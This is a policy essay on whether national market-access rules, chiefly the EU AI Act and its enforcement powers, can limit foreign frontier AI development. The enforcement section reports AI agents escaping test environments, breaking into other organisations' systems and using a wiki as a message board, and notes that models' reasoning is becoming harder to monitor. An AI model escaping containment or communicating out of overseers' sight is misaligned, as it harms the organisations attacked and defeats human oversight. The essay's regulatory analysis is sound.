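# Can national regulation of market access limit foreign AI capability development?

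## Three kinds of control: sale, development and supply

Every government can decide which products companies may offer on its territory, and some now apply that power to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets conditions for offering AI models and services there. However, the companies with the most capable systems build them elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether such a law limits how capable foreign AI systems become, and whether it helps the country that passes it to get those systems on acceptable terms.

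Suppose country A bans an AI service run by a firm in country B. The firm stops serving customers in A and continues to train stronger models. Two years later, A's banks and hospitals want the newest model, and the firm or B's government decides whether they may use it and under what conditions. A controlled the sale of the service on its own territory, but not the development of the models or the supply of the new one. To control development, it would have needed control over the chips and data centres that the firm depends on.

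### Where developers build frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the end of 2026, country B is in practice the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two the producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. According to figures they cite, the two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems, and the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from them. Woodward and Rogoyski see no other state on a credible path to its own frontier capability.

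Many writers call the larger dependent states "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to places that host no frontier developer but still have some say in how people use the models. Its borderline cases are France and Canada, where Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with less computation than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model in Californian law.

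How far China trails depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capability index, counts every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 as American. It puts Chinese models seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. A lead of a few per cent may well amount to some months of progress, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, but they disagree on whether a Chinese model has ever led. For A, the existence of a rival probably matters more than the exact gap, because a country that bans or loses access to one producer's service can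 try the other's.

### From the training run to the user abroad

A's ban comes late in a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes the stages before it. A developer first collects and cleans data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it on selected examples, rewarding wanted outputs and penalising others. This stage takes less computing power but more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, does not depend on whether anybody buys access to it.

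An input control acts during these stages by restricting what a developer needs to build AI, such as chips, chip-making machines, rented computing power or the outputs of stronger models. Outputs matter because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to copy part of its ability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. Restricting outputs therefore mainly holds back firms that are behind the leader.

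Next, the firm uses the model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They cite a statement by the head of the American developer Anthropic that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. They argue that internal use affects how soon the next products reach outsiders. In the case of A and B, the firm can therefore keep using the banned model to help build its successor.

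Kwon and Casper also observe that legal duties apply mainly once a developer releases a system. One exception is California's law on frontier developers, which explicitly covers internal use. But California is home to several of those developers, and A has no comparable power over an office in B.

The firm can release the model in two ways. It can keep the model on servers it controls or rents and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). It can then filter requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. "Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source", which formally requires the data recipe as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which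 came with that recipe. Without the recipe, users can run a model but cannot easily rebuild it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

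Supply control is the power of a firm or its government to decide, at release, who may use a system and on what terms. This control lasts as long as the service if the model is hosted. If the developer publishes the weights, control ends with the first download, although the developer can still keep its next model closed.

A's ban takes effect only at the last step, when somebody offers the model or a service built on it to users in A. The ban is a market rule, meaning a law or order that forbids offering an AI model or service within a territory or sets conditions for doing so.

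### Who can use which control

Any state can set rules for its own market, though firms care more about some markets than others. Developers and the producer states they operate from control supply. The United States used this control in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign use of two Anthropic models.

States that hold part of the chip supply chain can use input controls, and these are not always the states that produce AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China rely on others for advanced lithography, which prints circuits onto chips, and on factories in Taiwan. Schwab and colleagues count Taiwan among their middle powers. So a state can depend on foreign models and still hold something that the makers of those models cannot do without. If A is such a state, its strongest instrument may be control over that supply rather than over access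 to its consumers.

### The sceptical argument

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, gives a clear version of the case against expecting much from national rules. Koonin, a former US energy official now at the Hoover Institution, separates the use of AI within a country from the development of more capable systems. He thinks governments can regulate use, and notes that they already do. Of development he writes that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". Applied to A's ban, and extended to the question of access, the sceptical argument has four premises:

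1. A market rule binds only supply within the territory.
2. Capability is created in training, which happens elsewhere.
3. The developer can carry on without that market.
4. The developer and its government choose whom to serve.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion that A's ban does not limit what the firm in B can build. Premise 4 leads to a separate conclusion, that A cannot count on getting the result. A reader can accept either conclusion and reject the other.

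The claim that a market rule stops at the border is hard to dispute as a matter of law, but in practice a rule can change what a firm sells elsewhere if the firm finds it cheaper to follow A's requirements everywhere than to maintain two versions. Schwab and colleagues report that some argue a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, at little cost. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, which makes a separate version for each market expensive. A developer changing a model for all its users because of one country's law would be evidence against the claim, while keeping a special version for A or launching there later would be evidence for it.

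Training abroad also explains less of a model's capability than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets models work longer on problems and tends to help them solve more. Developers also use feedback from users to improve their systems. The premise would weaken if A's users supplied feedback that the firm could not get elsewhere, which seems unlikely for most countries, or if A's companies made a component that every large training run needs.

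Koonin would also doubt that controls on components can achieve much. He argues that the knowledge is public, that computing power is for sale, and that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. This fairly describes someone reproducing an older model, but it fits frontier development poorly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the normal unit of frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Few organisations can afford such a cluster and it is difficult to hide, which leaves more room for input controls than Koonin allows. This does not make A's market rule more effective, because the cluster is in B.

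The most uncertain premise is that the developer can carry on without the market, and much of the argument depends on it. Even if A's law cannot reach the training run, A's customers may be helping to pay for it. Koonin draws a comparison with banking, where supervisors have power because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A foreign AI developer needs none of these from A, but it may need the revenue.

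Woodward and Rogoyski give some reasons to think that it does. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, developers are borrowing far more than they earn, and American developers get a growing amount of revenue from users abroad. But investors are covering much of the cost. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and a firm that can raise money on that scale may be able to absorb the loss of a market, at least while investors remain confident. Slower sales would not settle the question, but a developer cancelling or postponing a training run after losing a large market would be much stronger evidence against the premise.

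The June 2026 order supports the sceptics on the question of who chooses the customers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that foreign revenue discourages developers from withdrawing their services, but concede that the order overrode this commercial interest. The sceptics' premise would look weaker if a dependent state obtained a guarantee of access that held up in a real dispute. It would also matter less to a state that had already stored good open weights and had the hardware to run them, although both producer states could still withhold later generations of models.

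### Four aims that need different evidence

People who disagree about market rules often have different aims in mind. The aim may be to stop a capability from existing, to slow its arrival, to make the models safer, or to keep their effects out of the country. A law can fail at one of these and succeed at another.

Stopping a capability requires restraining every developer that could build it, and A's ban restrains none of them. Koonin has this aim in mind when he calls for a move from preventing AI development to shaping it.

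Slowing is more plausible, but how much delay A can cause depends on whom the ban hurts. If it hurts only the leading firm, the delay is at most roughly the runner-up's lag, because once the runner-up catches up, the frontier advances at the runner-up's pace. The gaps that Epoch AI and Raschka report would limit the delay to months. The limit could be somewhat higher if the runner-up had been relying on distillation from the leader, and this limit doesn't apply if losing A's market hurts all the developers at once.

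Restricting sales makes models safer only if the firm would rather meet the conditions than lose the market. An outright ban can defeat its purpose, because a firm with no prospect of selling in A gains nothing there by changing its model. Conditional access preserves that incentive, and Schwab and colleagues suggest that several sizeable economies setting the same conditions would affect developers' incentives wherever they are based.

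Dependent states' rules on AI mostly govern its use, and so come closest to the aim of keeping effects out. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Many of the rules are only guidance or proposals, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. A binding rule on use lets A keep an AI service out of its hiring offices and courts, and Koonin does not object to that. But such a rule cannot prevent someone in a third country from using the same model for a cyberattack on A. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state may lose access to frontier models for its own defence while attackers still have models nearly as capable. Koonin proposes hardening critical infrastructure against such attacks, which A can do with or without a ban.

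## What a market-access law can require

A market-access law can set conditions on what a foreign developer does outside the territory. The EU AI Act, the most developed example, applies to foreign developers that supply a model in the Union, and its strongest sanction is removing the model from the Union. But several of its conditions concern what a developer does in its own offices and data centres, months before anyone in Europe can use the model. The sceptical argument's premise that a market rule binds only supply within the territory is therefore only partly true of the Act.

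### Whom the Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they have no office there. The European Commission's Q&A page *Scope and objectives* describes the law as covering public and private actors "inside and outside the EU".

"Placing on the market" is a term from EU product law that means making a model available on the Union market for the first time (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The term therefore covers free chatbots as well as paid subscriptions, regardless of where the developer trained the model.

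If country A had such a law, it would apply to the firm in B from the day the firm opened its service to customers in A, and the firm could avoid it by never offering the service there. Article 54 also requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they market a model, so the regulator has someone there to deal with.

### What providers must do

Article 53 covers all providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

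Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's list of harms includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

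Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. But providers carry out this evaluation themselves, and the Act doesn't require the kind of prior approval that a new medicine needs. Neither article caps capability, so a developer may build as strong a model as it can, provided that it documents and tests the model and deals with the risks.

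The EU's code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025 as a way to comply, comes closest to limiting development. Pistillo quotes a measure under which signatories "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. Taken literally, this could halt a training run in California. However, the code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Articles 53 and 55 in some other way.

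Signatories also have a good deal of say in what counts as acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has little power over the definitions it works with. In one of her examples, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena thinks such a decision may be defensible, but that regulators should make companies disclose it as a judgement rather than a technical result. If she is right, the code's promise about development binds a company mostly to its own standards.

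### Rules about the product and rules about its making

A product rule concerns properties an inspector could find in the product, such as whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent. A process rule concerns how the developer made the product, such as which data it used for training, whether it tested early versions, and how well it guarded the weights. Two models could behave identically even if only one complied with a process rule.

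Product rules are easier to enforce from a distance than process rules. An official in Brussels can send test prompts to a model and read the answers. To check a process rule, the official needs the developer's records and a way to verify them. But process rules are the ones that extend a market law to conduct abroad, and the AI Act contains several.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to reserve their works from text and data mining. According to Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this duty applies regardless of where the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

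Ordinary copyright law does not reach as far. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided in November 2025, the picture agency Getty had sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion for copying its photographs during training. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom.

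Getty kept a second claim, which came closer to a market rule. English law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty argued that the model was such an article. The judge accepted that an article could be intangible, but rejected the claim because the model's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only narrow trade mark findings, over generated images that bore its watermark. The judge later gave it permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so that part of the ruling may be overturned. An appeal would not bring back the claim about training.

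Getty had to show either that copying took place in the UK or that a copy had entered the country. The EU duty requires neither, because it applies when a provider chooses to sell in the EU. It is also a weaker remedy, since it obliges a company to have a policy but does not give a photographer damages for past copying. Its foreign reach rests largely on Recital 106, and Pistillo cites EU Court of Justice case law that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A provider could argue that Article 53 requires compliance with EU copyright law, and that EU copyright law does not apply to copying in Texas. Recital 106 supports the opposite reading, but a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

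Trade law leaves some room for rules on how imported goods are produced. In the leading World Trade Organization (WTO) case, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to protect sea turtles, for example with a trapdoor in the net. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may in principle make access to its market depend on the exporting country's policies, under an exception for conserving natural resources. But it ruled against the United States because of how American officials had applied the ban. They had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the American programme, had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had refused even turtle-safe shrimp from countries without certification. The United States then made the scheme more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate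 Body upheld it.

The EU could draw on this reasoning if a government challenged the AI Act. The Appellate Body noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, which connected fishing abroad with an American interest. Article 55 has a similar connection to the EU because it concerns risks within the Union. The Act also applies the same duties to European developers. But the parallel is loose because access to a hosted model is more likely a service than a good, and the WTO's services agreement has no exception for natural resources, though it has exceptions for public order, health and safety. A ruling might also do little to settle the dispute, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019.

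### The enforcement ladder

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German report on the threat of recalls, lists the four articles that contain them:

1. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Refusing is enough for a fine, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes, and so is a false, incomplete or misleading answer.
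2. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand the access that this requires. It can do this when the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding.
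4. Article 101 lets it impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Once a provider's worldwide turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover rather than a fixed amount. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Because sales outside Europe count, the fine can be large compared with what the company earns in Europe. A developer that leaves the EU may still owe fines for past breaches, but it incurs no new ones by selling elsewhere. If it has no assets in the EU, the Commission may struggle to collect, because courts in other countries seldom enforce foreign public penalties.

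Withdrawal stops further supply of a model within the Union, and recall aims to end its use by existing customers there. Even these measures, the strongest the EU has, do not affect customers in other countries and cannot make the developer delete the model's weights from its servers.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the Office,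 and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

By then both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen says it is new for the Commission to raise recalls publicly in connection with actual incidents.

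The two companies then received formal questions in early October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The questions covered external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

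In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has not restricted any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and public reports mention no restriction on any other provider's model. In early December, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is therefore still at the first stage of enforcement with these two companies, though Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. Four months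 is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, so the lack of a restriction so far is weak evidence about whether the Commission would impose one.

Staff may be a tighter constraint than law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. An earlier parliamentary reply by Virkkunen, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), gave a slightly higher number for AI safety. A few dozen officials therefore have to check the work of some of the world's richest companies. They can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and Virkkunen wants additional evaluation capacity by 2027. Bertuzzi adds that public bodies compete with private firms for the same experts, and that decisive action would probably anger Washington.

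European authorities have still received some information. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The prospect of enforcement may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to provide this access, but the timing doesn't establish how much. Before August, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about an earlier Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* records Regnier's response that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. But Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before then, and OpenAI had volunteered a model too.

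Critics want the Commission to use stronger enforcement measures. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups that asks for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify figures such as the computing power used.

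### Models that never reach the market

The firm in B might never sell its strongest model and use it only to help build the next one. Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not mention such use. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this use, but argues that it covers much of it.

The EU AI Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let it do things. The Act covers a system when a provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2 refers only to placing on the market, and the definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, the Act therefore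 does not cover a model that has not been placed on the market.

Pistillo's best reply relies on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A laboratory that wants a model to do research has to connect it to code, data and computing power, so it will nearly always have built a system. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker internal systems and leave out the most capable ones. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would surely invoke that exemption, and the dispute would then be over whether using a model to build the next product is "essential" to providing that product.

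The Act also exempts models and systems that serve only scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. On this reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one that speeds up the training of a commercial successor would not. Other authors compare the exemption with EU data protection law, under which scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. That would exempt far more of an AI company's internal work. Pistillo's reading fits the Act better, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Under the same recital, however, the Act does not apply to product-oriented research until someone puts the system into service, so its coverage of that research still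 depends on whether internal use counts as putting a system into service.

Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only if the provider makes the system available for use in the Union or on its market, the people using it are there, or somebody uses its output there. The firm in B might therefore escape the Act by keeping the model away from its European staff and not sending them the results, unless a court counted code the model had written for a product on sale in Europe as output used there. These restrictions would not greatly inconvenience a laboratory that does its main research at home.

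The AI Office may still learn about such a model indirectly. When a signatory of the code releases a model, it must report how it has used that model to develop others and outline how it plans to use other AI systems to improve the model. But the report can come months after the model is built. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to a document that Pistillo cites.

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may provide a first answer on how far the EU's AI Act applies inside a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) centres on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

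The lawyers have a strong case on models that were not yet on the market, since Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. It makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is hardly a planned test of that kind. The Commission's case is stronger for any model already on the market, because the provider has continuing duties to assess its risks and keep it secure. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, which Stan describes as a flagship, so the release dates could matter a lot.

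Hungary has proposed a more direct solution, placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which Martino Lena mentions in her article. European officials have no enforcement powers on American soil, so a team in San Francisco would need the company's consent and perhaps Washington's. The EU could try to make the company's consent a condition of selling in the EU, which would be an unusually intrusive process rule.

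Some companies might accept inspectors voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to having outside evaluators on its premises. Days before he made that commitment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access. Inspectors invited by a company would depend on its decisions about access.

### How many other states bind developers

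Few states have tried what the EU is doing. For their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July. They coded individual provisions rather than whole laws, because it is hard to tell from a law's title whom it binds. They examined four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and breach monitoring, and serious incident reporting. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

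Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions covered all four areas, and five of those had more than one provision in each. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Many countries had set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none had the power to act on what they found.

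The 22% is a share of provisions, not of countries or markets, so a minor reporting clause counts as much as a power to withdraw a model. It includes the EU, whose rules on these models are binding, so the figure for the other nineteen is presumably lower. The finding on evaluation duties does not depend on such counting. It matters more here because it means that the evidence on whether a state without frontier developers can impose such a duty on foreign developers comes from a single jurisdiction.

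Any of these states could attach conditions to the sale of models, as the EU has done, and the conditions could cover training abroad. Schwab and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic about the law when they describe these states as having to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample. They have no less legal power over their own markets than the EU has over its own, but a developer would give up far less revenue by staying away.

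## Whether developers change their models to comply

The EU may not need legal power over American laboratories to influence how they train models. A developer might train its models differently so that it can sell them in Europe, and if it sold the same models everywhere, European law would have shaped a capability built in the United States. Market rules could therefore influence capability even though the sceptics are right that it comes from training, which happens elsewhere.

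### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how firms that adjust their products to EU rules often sell the adjusted products in other countries too, because following one strict standard costs less than following several. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels Effect. In the de jure effect, other governments copy EU law. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions, all of which a territory must meet to have such influence. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied similar conditions to the draft AI Act a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

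The territory first needs a consumer market so large that firms can hardly avoid it. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Mok considers the size of its market as much of an asset in AI as it was for earlier digital services (*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence*). Market size alone does not show whether developers could do without the revenue.

It also needs regulators with the expertise and authority to use that market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to do well here. The record so far is mixed, because few officials are available to evaluate models. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear.

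Bradford's next condition is the political will to make strict rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the AI Act by far the world's most comprehensive legal framework on AI. But the political will behind it may be weakening. Mok reports complaints, especially from France and Germany, that the Act overburdens start-ups, and the European Parliament has been considering a package that would loosen data rules for AI development.

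The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave a strict jurisdiction, with consumers, who mostly stay. Training runs are as mobile as capital, so a law that applied only to training in the EU would drive training out. The AI Act avoids this problem by regulating sales in the EU.

The last condition is that firms cannot easily treat one market differently from the rest. Bradford thinks this condition best explains why firms follow EU rules worldwide in some industries and not in others. The obstacle can be legal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and remain apart in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for all. It can also be technical, if a firm cannot separate its data systems by region, or economic, if separate production would lose economies of scale. Some firms also want a uniform brand,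 or do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about consumers and probably the one about market size. Capacity and political will are in doubt. The main dispute is over divisibility, or how cheaply a developer can comply in one market while doing something different elsewhere.

### Four responses and their costs

When country A passes a new rule, a developer in country B can sell one compliant model everywhere, make a separate version for A, delay its launch there, or stay out of A altogether.

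Siegmann and Anderljung break this choice down into costs. A firm with a separate version has to develop and maintain two products and work out which customers are in A, for example from their internet addresses. A firm that complies everywhere avoids both costs, but it has to meet A's requirements for all its customers and may lose sales if customers elsewhere like the compliant product less.

These costs can be put into a simple comparison. Let D be the extra cost of a separate version, and W the cost of extending A's requirement to the rest of the world, including any lost sales. The firm does better to comply everywhere if W is smaller than D. If C is the cost of complying within A, entering the market makes sense only if

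earnings in A > C + the smaller of W and D.

Delay makes sense if it reduces these costs by more than the firm loses in sales. That could happen if A's regulator is about to clarify the law.

The cost of offering a separate version for the regulated market depends mainly on how early in development it has to diverge from the version sold elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call divergence near the start "early forking". A requirement for more representative training data may force a developer to collect new data and train again, whereas a chatbot can meet a duty to identify itself as an AI with one line on the screen. Siegmann and Anderljung also give the example of Tesla, which used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

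Training separate models for different markets has become much more expensive since 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of training GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, at about $4.6 million, while a leading system now costs hundreds of millions. So if a rule requires a different training run, a developer has a stronger reason than before to train one model for all markets. Changes made after training, such as filters and notices, remain cheap.

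### A worked example

Suppose the firm in B expects to earn €1 billion in A and €9 billion elsewhere over a model's lifetime, before compliance costs. The figures in this example are invented.

Country A first requires a safety report, which costs the firm €5 million to write. Writing similar reports for every other country would cost another €20 million, mostly for answering officials' questions. Limiting the report to A costs €1 million, so the firm writes one only for A and does not change the model.

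A then requires developers to leave certain material out of the training data. Screening the data costs €50 million, and training and maintaining a second model costs €400 million. The compliant model is slightly weaker. If this reduces the firm's earnings outside A by 2%, or €180 million, selling the compliant model everywhere is cheaper than maintaining two, so A's rule changes the model sold in every country.

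| A's requirement | Cost of extending it worldwide (W) | Cost of a separate version (D) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report | €20 million | €1 million | Report for A only |
| Different training data, 2% of other earnings lost | €180 million | €400 million | One compliant model |
| Different training data, 10% of other earnings lost | €900 million | €400 million | Compliant model for A only |

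If selling the weaker, compliant model everywhere would lose the firm 10% of its earnings outside A, the firm makes a separate model for A and sells the stronger one elsewhere. So a rule is least likely to spread when complying with it makes the model much weaker. If A were worth only €200 million, the firm would stay out even in the 2% case, because complying would cost €230 million.

The result also depends on whether the firm has to train twice. If it could satisfy A's regulator by adjusting a finished model for €30 million, it would do that for A alone, and the worldwide effect would disappear. A regulator who wants to influence training abroad therefore needs a requirement that developers cannot meet by adjusting a finished model, but that customers elsewhere hardly notice.

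### Whether a frontier model is divisible

Joel Christoph, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, is among those who think that a developer can offer the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork between markets. In an April 2026 article, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, he contrasts AI with data processing. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, made firms rebuild their storage and consent systems, and they then had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer has already paid for the expensive part, the model, so offering two levels of documentation costs it little.

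According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argued the opposite about the EU's code of practice in October 2025, writing for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research programme. They report Iradukunda's view that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

The two positions are closer than they look because Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where a duty to reduce risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves. He adds that EU requirements could shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough. Developers can build a requirement into a model if they know about it before training, but otherwise they will look for a filter.

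Who is right depends on the measure in question. A developer cannot secure a model for European customers only, because a thief who copies its weights gets the whole model. This resembles Bradford's example of mergers. Testing is also hard to confine to one market, because a developer that tests a model for biological risks to sell it in France still knows the results when it sells the model in Brazil. But knowing about a risk does not oblige the developer to reduce it in Brazil.

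Measures to reduce risk can apply in every market or only in some. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which affects every user, or place a filter in front of a hosted model and switch it on only for some accounts. These filters do not work for open-weight models, because users can remove them, so the developer has to build the protection into the weights or withhold the model. Reports to a regulator are the easiest to confine to one market. Iradukunda's argument is therefore convincing for security and testing, and Christoph's is convincing for reporting.

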